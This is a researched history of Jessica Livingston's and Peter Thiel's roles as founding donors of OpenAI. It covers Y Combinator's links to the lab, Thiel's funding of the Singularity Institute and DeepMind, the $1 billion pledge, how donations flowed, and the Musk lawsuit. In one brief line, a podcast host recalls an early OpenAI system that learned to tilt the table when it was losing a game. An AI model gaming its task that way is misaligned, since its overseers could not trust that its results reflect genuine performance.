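# Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel as founding donors of OpenAI

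## The December 2015 launch and Jessica Livingston's place in it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel were two of its first nine named donors. Livingston is a cofounder of Y Combinator (YC), which has invested in very young startups and advised their founders since 2005. Thiel is a venture capitalist who cofounded the payments company PayPal.

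The list of donors comes from the post that announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed it. Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments firm Stripe, and Sutskever, the research director, was a well-known machine learning researcher. They wrote that they wanted to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a financial return. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, then YC's president, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

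Brockman and Sutskever thought that AI might one day match people at nearly every intellectual task, that nobody could say when, and that it could do society great good or harm. The usual name for such a system is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On an early "About" page, OpenAI gave its mission as finding "the path to safe artificial general intelligence". "Safe" refers to AI safety, the work and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

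The launch post has little on that subject, and the version now online lacks the word "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends "as possible". Either OpenAI cut the word later, or the press release and the web page differed from the start.

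Six of the nine donors were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Livingston, Thiel and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Two were companies, Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology firm Infosys. The ninth was YC Research, a nonprofit research arm linked to Y Combinator. According to the post, the donors had together "committed $1 billion", and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

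Brockman and Sutskever gave no sum for any of the nine donors, so their post does not show how much Livingston or Thiel had given or meant to give. The total was also a statement of intent. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

Early coverage blurred some of these details. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote in *Fortune* that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion, although donors to a nonprofit get no shares. An article on the World Economic Forum's site, *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), described Livingston as "another Y Combinator founder", which wrongly implied that Altman was one too. It also listed Y Combinator as a backer where OpenAI had listed YC Research. These small errors were easy to make because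 the boundary between Y Combinator and OpenAI was unclear in 2015.

### How OpenAI grew out of Y Combinator

Altman joined YC's first group of startups in the summer of 2005, as a Stanford sophomore with a phone location app called Loopt. He became a part-time partner there in 2011 and president in 2014.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He thought he could attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and if the project worked, the staff would earn what people at a successful startup earn. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit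 against him and appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

A month later Altman had a five-part plan, which The Verge described in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of exhibits from the 2026 trial. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, California. They would receive a competitive salary and equity in YC.

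The YC equity was the unusual part of the design. A researcher who owned a little of YC could grow rich if its startups did well, whatever became of the AI work. Altman wrote that the upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", so nobody would have a personal financial reason to release a system that was dangerous or merely lucrative. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Neither Livingston nor Thiel was among the five, though Altman offered Thiel's part-time partnership at YC as a model for how Musk might take part. The Decoder reproduces Musk's reply from late that evening, "Agree on all".

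By November the working name was YC AI, and Altman was planning a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk, who had agreed earlier, now objected that the laboratory should be "independent from (but supported by) YC" and should not sound like a subsidiary. He also disliked the YC equity, because he thought that holding stock in one organisation while drawing a salary from another made people's incentives less clear. Altman had hoped the equity would do nearly the opposite. Yet in another email that month, Musk suggested that staff might convert cash pay into YC or SpaceX stock. Altman was still proposing that the laboratory share a building with YC and use its lawyers.

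The OpenAI announced in the launch post was formally independent, but its leadership, donors and technical team all included YC people. Altman was co-chair and a donor, and YC Research was also a donor. Of YC's four founders, Trevor Blackwell was on the founding technical team and Livingston was a donor. If Thiel's part-time partnership counts, four of the nine donors had a YC connection.

Brockman broadly confirmed this account when he testified in 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* reports him saying that the founders first meant OpenAI to be a research arm of Y Combinator. The court also saw an email in which he asked Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, for a donation. He told her that the donors included Musk, Livingston, Hoffman and Thiel, and that he was "personally donating $100,000". The email is good evidence that OpenAI used Livingston's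 and Thiel's names to attract other donors, but weak evidence that either had paid anything, because Brockman did not end up giving the $100,000, the only sum it mentions.

### Livingston's work at Y Combinator

Livingston's background was outside computing. Wikipedia's *Jessica Livingston* records a degree in English and a job as vice president of marketing at the financial firm Adams Harkness. In 2007 she published *Founders at Work*, a book of interviews with people who had started technology companies, and in 2008 she married her YC co-founder, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham. In a 2018 talk, published on Y Combinator's site as *Jessica Livingston Shares 9 Things She Learned From Founding YC*, she described YC as the first startup accelerator, with thousands of others now following it.

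*Jessica Livingston* (Graham, 2015), by her husband, is the fullest account of what she did at YC. Graham wrote that they decided one night to start YC and recruited Blackwell and Robert Morris the next day. Graham and Livingston ran it day to day. Everything went through her first, including whom to fund and whom to hire, and she had the last word.

Livingston's particular job was judging people. YC invests so early that there is often no product or sales record, so the partners can judge only the founders. In interviews the three men asked technical questions while Livingston mostly watched. Graham thought many applicants probably took her for a secretary. She did not mind, because people are easier to observe when they do not notice the observer. The men would then ask her what "the Social Radar" thought of the applicants. She was looking for fakers, and YC turned down people whose character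 the partners doubted, even when it expected them to succeed. It also funded some people despite doubting their ideas. The partners thought Airbnb was a bad idea but backed it because they liked the founders.

Graham is hardly a neutral witness, and he says Livingston read the essay before he published it. But he was in the room, and he quotes a colleague, Harj Taggar, who remembered that her few questions tended to reveal more than the founders realised. Graham published the essay in November 2015, the month before OpenAI's launch, and thanked Altman for reading a draft, but he wrote nothing in it about AI.

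Livingston's judgment of founders matters to OpenAI's history mainly because Altman was one of the people she judged. She helped interview him in 2005. Nine years later, "we asked you to take over YC as president when Paul retired," she told him on The Social Radars, the podcast she hosts with her longtime YC colleague Carolynn Levy. Her "we" doesn't make clear how much of that choice was hers, but if Graham is right that she had the last word, much of it probably was. The presidency gave Altman the building, equity and lawyers that he was offering Musk a year later. Livingston herself had no title at OpenAI, and the launch post didn't list her among the staff or scientific advisers. Her only known contributions to the founding were a donation of unknown size and the use of her name.

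### What Livingston and Graham have said since

Livingston appears never to have explained publicly why she gave. Graham's essay suggests this may be partly because she hates attention and dreads seeming to show off. By his account, she once wrote three essays about a controversy over YC and female founders but published none of them.

In a podcast interview with Altman, released in March 2025 as *Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*, Livingston said that he had started OpenAI "as a side project to explore AI". She also told him that she had photographed his calendar for 1 April 2015 because she was amazed to see meetings with Musk, Tim Cook of Apple, Larry Page of Google and the investor John Doerr all on one day. Altman thought this was when he was trying to set up OpenAI. The date is nearly eight weeks before the email in which he asked Musk about a Manhattan Project, so either he had begun sounding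 people out well before that email or he was misremembering.

Altman added that everyone had been willing to meet him in those days, but that it had still been "shockingly hard to actually raise money". He had expected the research to be expensive and had probably underestimated the cost by a factor of a hundred. "And you can't get that from donations," Livingston replied. "Come on." She was one of the original donors herself, though she did not mention it. Her reply suggests that by then she thought the donation-funded laboratory could not have lasted, as Altman did. It is weak evidence of what she hoped for in 2015.

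Livingston openly sided with Altman over the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive and took him back within a week. Altman recalled that she had sent "the nicest note or tweet" in the middle of it. He admitted in the interview that his first response to an approach about returning had been to demand that all the directors resign, and that this had not been constructive. Livingston said she didn't blame him at all. She asked whether the dismissal would have happened if Hoffman had still been on the board, and Altman said no. When he mentioned that some of the directors' concerns had been about AI safety, she did not pursue it. It was Levy who said she was still "creeped out" by an early OpenAI system that had learned to tilt the table when it was losing a game. Livingston was interviewing an old friend with limited time, so this doesn't show that she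 is indifferent to AI safety, but the interview gives no evidence that safety motivated her gift.

The public statements about Altman's exit from YC in 2019 come from Graham. In the interview, Livingston gave only the dates of Altman's presidency. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes Graham's May 2024 account in full. According to Graham, Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, "we (specifically Jessica)" told him that if he was going to work on OpenAI full time, YC should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham added that they would have been just as happy if Altman had chosen YC.

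Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a harsher account in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, in passages that Daring Fireball also reproduces. They reported that several YC partners had complained to Graham about Altman by 2018, and that Graham and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman, who agreed to leave but later resisted. They also reported that Graham told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Graham denied that he and Livingston had removed Altman over the partners' distrust. He remembered making a narrower remark after Altman had resigned. By his account, when one partner told him that he and some others had been discontented, Graham replied that Altman had always reported the opposite and must have been "either out of touch or lying".

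Both accounts place Livingston in the conversation that led to Altman's departure, but they disagree about the reason. Farrow and Marantz relied on several unnamed YC founders and partners and on documents from the time. Graham took part and speaks under his own name, but he also told *The New Yorker* that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", which sounds like more than asking Altman to choose between two jobs.

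The technology writer John Gruber (2026) of Daring Fireball reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, citing an unnamed person who knows several of OpenAI's investors. At the $852 billion valuation of the time, that stake would be worth a little over $5 billion. Gruber argued that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should mention it. The same applies to Livingston's warm words on her podcast. Gruber also wrote that Graham personally has billions at stake, but the figure alone does not show this, because Gruber did not report how much of YC's holding belongs to Graham or to Livingston. The holding is also separate from Livingston's 2015 donation, since a gift to a nonprofit buys no shares.

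## Peter Thiel's road to OpenAI: the Singularity Institute, DeepMind and Sam Altman

Thiel had been funding work on advanced AI for almost ten years when OpenAI named him as a donor. His first gifts went to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged twenty, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones, after which nobody can forecast the future. The organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

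### A charity that hoped to build the AI itself

The institute Yudkowsky started moved gradually from trying to speed up AI to worrying about its dangers, though short histories often date the change to around 2005. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, quotes the purpose on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity, and he published a long technical document on the idea in 2001. But he only came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality some time between 2000 and 2003. By the time Thiel arrived, the institute's staff wanted to build a superhuman AI and also feared what a badly designed one would do.

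The Singularity Institute also spent part of its budget on an attempt to build AGI during some of the years when Thiel was a leading donor. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel became its director of research, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped him found OpenCog, a software project aimed at general AI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

The larger plan continued after OpenCog. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes (Karnofsky 2011). The staff told him they were still laying "the basic groundwork for a project to build an FAI" (Friendly AI), and that with the right team the project might cost several million dollars a year. They were also reluctant to publish anything that would help other people build AGI, because they wanted a friendly system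 to come before an unfriendly one.

The institute changed course at the end of 2012. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the director described the previous twelve years as mostly "movement-building". The institute had just sold its annual conference, and after changing its name to MIRI, it concentrated on mathematical research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, dates the shift to full-time technical research to 2013. Even then, the purpose stated on MIRI's tax forms included building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

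### What Thiel gave

Thiel's first recorded gift to the Singularity Institute was a pledge to match donations made from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, up to $100,000. According to Timelines, other donors gave enough to reach the limit. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006. The institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier.

The 2007 drive was bigger, but Thiel pledged less than its headline figure suggests. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) repeated the announcement of a $400,000 challenge "backed by" Thiel. In his own statement, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quoted from the appeal, Thiel said he had pledged $200,000 in matching funds, plus $50,000 if donors matched half the challenge within 45 days.

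He seems to have paid less than that. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no connection to the institute, went through its tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found $125,000 from Thiel for 2007, exactly half of his maximum pledge. The most likely explanation is that other donors didn't give enough to trigger the rest, though some of the money may have arrived in a later tax year.

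By 2010 the institute depended heavily on him. Its staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. These rough figures, given in conversation, put his share between a third and a half. Some of his money may have come through an event he held in late 2010 for eight unusual charities, including the institute. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*, Thiel's foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per charity. With about 200 guests, no charity could have got much more than $200,000 from the match.

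The usually cited total, about $1.6 million, comes from MIRI, whose *Top Contributors* (updated April 2026) lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation without dates. The gifts for 2006, 2007 and 2010 add up to $475,000, so most of the total is undated in these sources. The total may leave out some of Thiel's personal giving, since his first matching drive opened in 2005 and Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) dates the foundation to 2006.

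According to Timelines, which relies on a list of the foundation's donations, the foundation gave to MIRI until 2015. MIRI now counts it as a past contributor, which means that it gave less than $500 in the five years before MIRI's update. So 2015 is the best available end date, but there is no stated reason why the giving stopped. OpenAI launched the same year, but nothing shows that Thiel moved money from MIRI to OpenAI.

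These sums were small for Thiel but large for the institute. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds anti-ageing research. That was more than twice the total MIRI records from his foundation. MIRI's income in 2015 alone was about $1.6 million. But in an early draft of his study, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart concluded that the institute could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support.

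Thiel's endorsement was also useful. Karnofsky told the staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them. When he asked for signs of outside support, they named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, as probably their two biggest endorsers.

### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

Thiel also helped start the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was one of six co-sponsors. Thiel gave a talk and moderated the day with the institute's director, Tyler Emerson. The speakers included the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In 2007 Thiel was master of ceremonies and hosted the opening party at his San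 Francisco house. None of these sources gives a separate sum for his support of the Summits.

Thiel was still taking part in 2009, when he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. The New Atlantis reported him as saying that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age, and that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world."

Thiel met two of DeepMind's founders through the 2010 Summit, held in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher, both spoke there. They were about to start a London company with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI, a goal few investors would have taken seriously. *Ego, Fear and Money*, a December 2023 article by Cade Metz and colleagues in *The New York Times*, describes how Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel, whose venture capital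 firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million. Hassabis has said that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, which Thiel had played at a nationally ranked level as a student.

This was an investment, unlike the gifts to the institute. Founders Fund bought shares in DeepMind, partly with other people's money, and made a profit when Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. But Thiel did not keep charity and business strictly apart. Fortune reported in 2014 that his foundation had given money to 19 for-profit startups in two years, which is very unusual for a charity.

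### Thiel and Altman

Thiel's connection with Altman began separately, through startup investing. In 2012, after selling Loopt, Altman set up the venture fund Hydrazine Capital with his brother Jack. According to Tad Friend's 2016 profile of Altman in *The New Yorker*, the fund had $21 million, including a large investment from Thiel, and Altman put three-quarters of it into YC companies. Keach Hagey, who wrote the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, describes Thiel as a mentor to him from then on.

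In March 2015 Altman announced that Thiel was joining YC as a part-time partner. That June, when Altman held up Thiel's role as a model for Musk, he added that Thiel was by then "very involved". He was writing about YC in general, so this is not evidence that Thiel helped to plan the AI laboratory. But Thiel, one of the richest investors Altman knew, was also his colleague while he was looking for backers.

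The partnership ended within two years of OpenAI's launch. In October 2016, when Thiel's support for Donald Trump's presidential campaign angered many people in Silicon Valley, Altman and Graham publicly refused to drop him. By November 2017, YC had added a line to its old announcement to say that Thiel was no longer affiliated with YC.

### Whether Thiel's money launched the AI boom

*Wired* ran an excerpt from Hagey's book in 2025 under the headline *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Good evidence supports each separate step in that story. Thiel paid for much of the institute's work and helped start its conference. DeepMind's founders met him through that conference and through Yudkowsky, and his firm invested early in their company. Google then bought DeepMind, and Altman pitched his laboratory to Musk as a rival to Google.

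In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" when hardly anyone respectable discussed AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development stopped, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started. He credited Yudkowsky's ideas and introductions, and didn't mention Thiel.

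"Launched" is harder to defend, because it implies that without Thiel the boom would have come much later or not at all. Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor, since they had a serious scientific plan and within three years Google and Facebook were both competing for people like them. But a year's delay in 2010 might also have ended the company, and the surviving evidence is not enough to settle the question.

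Much of the technical work also came from elsewhere. A 2012 image-recognition system by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto turned the field towards deep learning. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Neither depended on Thiel's money. Sutskever went from Toronto to Google and then to OpenAI. Thiel contributed by giving DeepMind early money and credibility, and DeepMind's success under Google was one of the reasons OpenAI was founded.

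### What Thiel thought about AI before OpenAI

Thiel gave his fullest early explanation of his support for the institute in an interview with Ronald Bailey at the 2007 Summit, published in Reason as *"Technology Is at the Center"*. He described the institute's staff as very smart people working on an important problem. His rule for philanthropy was to fund things that would benefit everybody but that no market would fund, typically because the payoff was twenty to forty years away. He thought governments and universities neglected such work because it was too unconventional.

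Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel agreed that there were dangers, but said that if virtuous people gave up the technologies, evil people would develop them, and only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone from doing so. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard" and complained that regulation was holding them back.

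So Thiel already opposed slowing AI down when he was one of the main donors to a charity concerned with its dangers. He may not have seen a conflict, since a person could believe in both speed and Friendly AI as long as the safe design was ready in time. The institute's plan at the time was to get a friendly AI built first, and its 2011 appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, quoted Thiel as wanting "substantive research" on how to make AI friendly to humans.

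Thiel was much less sure that any of this would happen soon. In 2007 he told Bailey that he wasn't predicting a Singularity, only saying that the potential for one existed, and that if computer chips stopped improving, hopes for AI might be put off by centuries. In *Zero to One*, his September 2014 book on startups with Blake Masters, he argued that computers would mostly complement workers. He gave the example of PayPal, where software flagged suspicious payments and human analysts made the final judgment. He allowed that an AI surpassing people in everything might bring either utopia or ruin, but wrote that "replacement by computers is a worry for the 22nd century."

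OpenAI named him as a donor fifteen months later. He may have changed his mind, since DeepMind was progressing quickly and he had been close to it. Or he may have kept to his old rule and treated OpenAI as another long-term project that no market would pay for. That explanation fits OpenAI's nonprofit form, but it fits less well with DeepMind, where his own firm had funded the same kind of research as a business. Friendship with Altman could also explain the gift, whatever Thiel thought about AI. No statement from Thiel at the time about why he backed OpenAI seems to survive, and the launch post quotes none of the donors.

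## From a $1 billion pledge to the money OpenAI received

The $1 billion in the launch post was mostly Elon Musk's idea. Musk later sued OpenAI over its move away from a purely nonprofit form, and OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims that the other founders had proposed to start by raising $100 million. Musk wanted them to "say that we are starting with a $1B funding commitment", and he promised to "cover what anyone else doesn't provide."

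OpenAI had a reason to make Musk's promise look as large as possible, and elsewhere in the same document its lawyers wrote that he had pledged the whole $1 billion. His own words support a slightly different reading, that he promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't give. They gave about $95 million, so under that reading Musk would owe about $905 million, which is close to the full pledge. Musk set no deadline in the words OpenAI quoted.

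The $1 billion total, even divided by the nine donors, is almost useless for estimating what Livingston or Thiel pledged. Before Musk got involved, the founders hoped to raise $100 million from all donors combined. They reached $1 billion because he offered a guarantee.

### How a gift reached OpenAI

OpenAI became a Delaware corporation on 8 December 2015, three days before its launch. It did not yet have 501(c)(3) status, which lets donors deduct their gifts from their federal taxable income. In the meantime it used a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts gifts for a project and passes the money on as grants. The donor gets the tax deduction straight away but must give up control of the money.

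OpenAI's sponsor was YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in Musk's case, available on FindLaw, describes how his gifts reached OpenAI. OpenAI told Musk to give through YC.org, which assured him before he paid that it could grant the money to OpenAI. Other early donors probably got the same instruction. If so, anything Livingston or Thiel paid in the first months went to a YC charity first. It also seems likely that YC Research, one of the nine named donors, was the same body as YC.org, in which case it was partly passing on other people's money.

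Once OpenAI had its own tax status, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at the investment companies Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to such a fund take the tax deduction in the year they give and can later recommend which charity should receive the money. But the organisation that runs the fund legally owns the money and can refuse the recommendation, and the donor can't get the money back. Refusals seem to have been a theoretical risk here, since neither side in the lawsuit could point to a time when YC.org or the funds had failed to send Musk's money where he asked.

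These arrangements became important in court when OpenAI (2025) argued in an October 2025 motion that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI". He had given to YC.org and two funds, taken the tax benefits and surrendered ownership, so in OpenAI's view he had no standing to sue over what happened to the money afterwards. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, writing that Musk had kept the right to advise the funds and had used it to send money to OpenAI. She also thought that OpenAI's rule would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

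On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder noted that the jury answered only the questions about timing, which left open whether OpenAI had broken any duty to its donors. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

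### Why the tax returns do not settle it

American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, that shows the total contributions they received. They must also report their larger donors to the tax authorities, but they may remove the names from the public copy. OpenAI's public returns can therefore confirm how much it received without showing whether any of it came from Livingston or Thiel.

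Even a complete list of names might not show who gave the money. When a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, the charity receives the money from the organisation that runs the fund and may record that organisation's name instead of the donor's. Private foundations, by contrast, must publish the grants they make, so a gift to OpenAI from the Thiel Foundation should appear in the foundation's return, but a gift from Thiel's personal wealth would not.

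OpenAI told the court that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no donations with donor-imposed restrictions. If that is right, neither Livingston nor Thiel formally restricted their gifts to AI safety or any other purpose. Musk maintained that his own gifts were conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit and open source. Gonzalez Rogers thought there was enough evidence on both sides for a trial.

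### How much arrived

OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, according to its October motion, which took the figure from its tax filings. That is 13.3 percent of $1 billion. OpenAI blacked out the breakdown by donor in the public copy, but the largest amounts have been disclosed elsewhere.

Although Musk was OpenAI's most closely examined donor, a firm figure for his donations emerged only at trial. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) put the total at over $44 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony under oath: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

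The $38 million includes $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The other $25.3 million or so amounts to about five of the $5 million quarterly payments Musk made in 2016 and 2017. He stopped these in 2017, when he and the other founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. OpenAI says he abandoned his pledge because he couldn't have control, while Musk testified that he had lost trust in his co-founders. He kept paying towards the rent for two and a half years after he left the board.

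The next largest sum was probably a grant from Open Philanthropy (2017), which recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting influence more than it wanted to fund research, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Its announcement records a recommendation, which is stronger than a casual pledge but does not prove that OpenAI received all three payments.

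Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, gave OpenAI $20,008,279 in 2018, according to a court filing of "undisputed facts" that lists contributions from people other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reported that his donation was the second largest on the list. The largest may have been Open Philanthropy's.

The three gifts come to about $88 million. How much that leaves for everyone else depends on whether OpenAI counted the rent money as part of its $133.2 million:

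| Millions of dollars | Rent counted in the total | Rent not counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All contributions, 2016–2020 | 133.2 | 133.2 |
| Musk | 38.0 | 25.3 |
| Open Philanthropy, if paid in full | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Newell | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Everyone else | 45.2 | 57.9 |

The lower remainder is more likely because Gonzalez Rogers described the whole $38 million, including rent, as donations that reached OpenAI through YC.org and the donor-advised funds. OpenAI would normally have recorded money received that way as contributions.

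### What Livingston and Thiel may have given

No reliable figure for Livingston's or Thiel's gift is public. The filing that lists Newell's donation may also list one or both of theirs, but PC Gamer reported only Newell's sum from it.

The totals at least set a rough ceiling on what Livingston and Thiel could have given. Altman told the jury that he had given $3.75 million when the nonprofit started, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If OpenAI counted that money in the same total, the lower estimate leaves about $41 million in gifts from Livingston, Thiel and many other people combined.

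On 20 February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced a group of new donors that included some of those people. The new donors were Newell, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Michael Seibel of Y Combinator, Jaan Tallinn, and the married Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. OpenAI added that Reid Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution" and that Musk was leaving the board but would continue to donate. It gave no amounts. Livingston and Thiel were founding donors, so their absence from a list of new donors is not evidence that they hadn't paid. But OpenAI mentioned no increase from either of them, although it did mention Hoffman's.

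If Open Philanthropy was the only donor above Newell on the court's list, neither Livingston nor Thiel made a donation of more than about $20 million in those years. This assumes that OpenAI listed their gifts under their own names, which it may not have done if they gave through a fund or a sponsor.

Either Livingston or Thiel could also have given nothing, as Greg Brockman did. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* reports that when Musk's lawyer raised Brockman's unpaid $100,000 at the trial, he said, "I did not end up donating, that's true." OpenAI could also give public credit for something other than a gift. In 2016, Microsoft supplied it with discounted computing power and was named as a sponsor.

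Of the six individuals named in the launch post, Musk and Altman have sworn to how much they gave, and Brockman has sworn that he gave nothing. Hoffman was evidently contributing by 2018, since OpenAI announced an increase in his contributions. There is no comparable evidence for Livingston or Thiel. Because Brockman was named in the post and gave nothing, the post alone isn't proof that either of them paid. His case isn't a reason to think they broke their word, though, since he was an employee of the laboratory and they were wealthy outsiders whom it had asked for money.

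### Donations and shares

OpenAI had no shares to buy until March 2019, when it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. By then the founders had concluded that general AI would need far more money than donors would give. OpenAI's counterclaims mention an estimate of $10 billion, ten times the original pledge, which donors had not met. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, as much as the nine founding donors had promised together.

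Hoffman donated to OpenAI and also invested in its subsidiary. The investment gave him a financial interest in OpenAI that his donations had not. In March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that "Reid and Vinod" had led the subsidiary's first investment round, evidently meaning Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. OpenAI says it also offered Musk shares in the subsidiary and that he declined.

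The donors' money had nevertheless helped build what the investors were buying into. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. A year earlier, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned of Altman's commercial plans, he wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had paid to bring researchers together in an open project so that OpenAI could build a closed, profit-making one on top of it.

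The launch post names Thiel but not his firm, Founders Fund. Press reports have since named the firm as an investor in OpenAI. It could not have bought shares before the subsidiary was created in 2019, and the date of its first purchase is unconfirmed. Even a large holding would show only that the firm expected OpenAI to become more valuable, not that Thiel had kept his earlier promise to the nonprofit.

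Livingston may well have an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, as one of its founders, but neither she nor YC appears to have disclosed one. Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC. This supports John Gruber's report that YC owns a stake, but not his estimate of its size. YC must have acquired its stake in 2019 or later, for the same reason that Founders Fund must have.

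## Thiel's turn against AI safety advocacy and regulation

Thiel seems not to have explained his gift to OpenAI, but he has explained why he soured on the Singularity Institute, most fully in a speech to the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in January 2023. A blog post from that month, *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), transcribes the passage. Thiel recalled that in about 2003 people were still hopeful about AI. They thought a machine as clever as a human would be somewhat dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly, but they wanted it built. He had understood the institute to be pushing for faster progress, with a little care.

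By 2015, when Thiel got back in touch with many of the people involved, he felt they were no longer pushing AI so hard. He said the institute had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, while the Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

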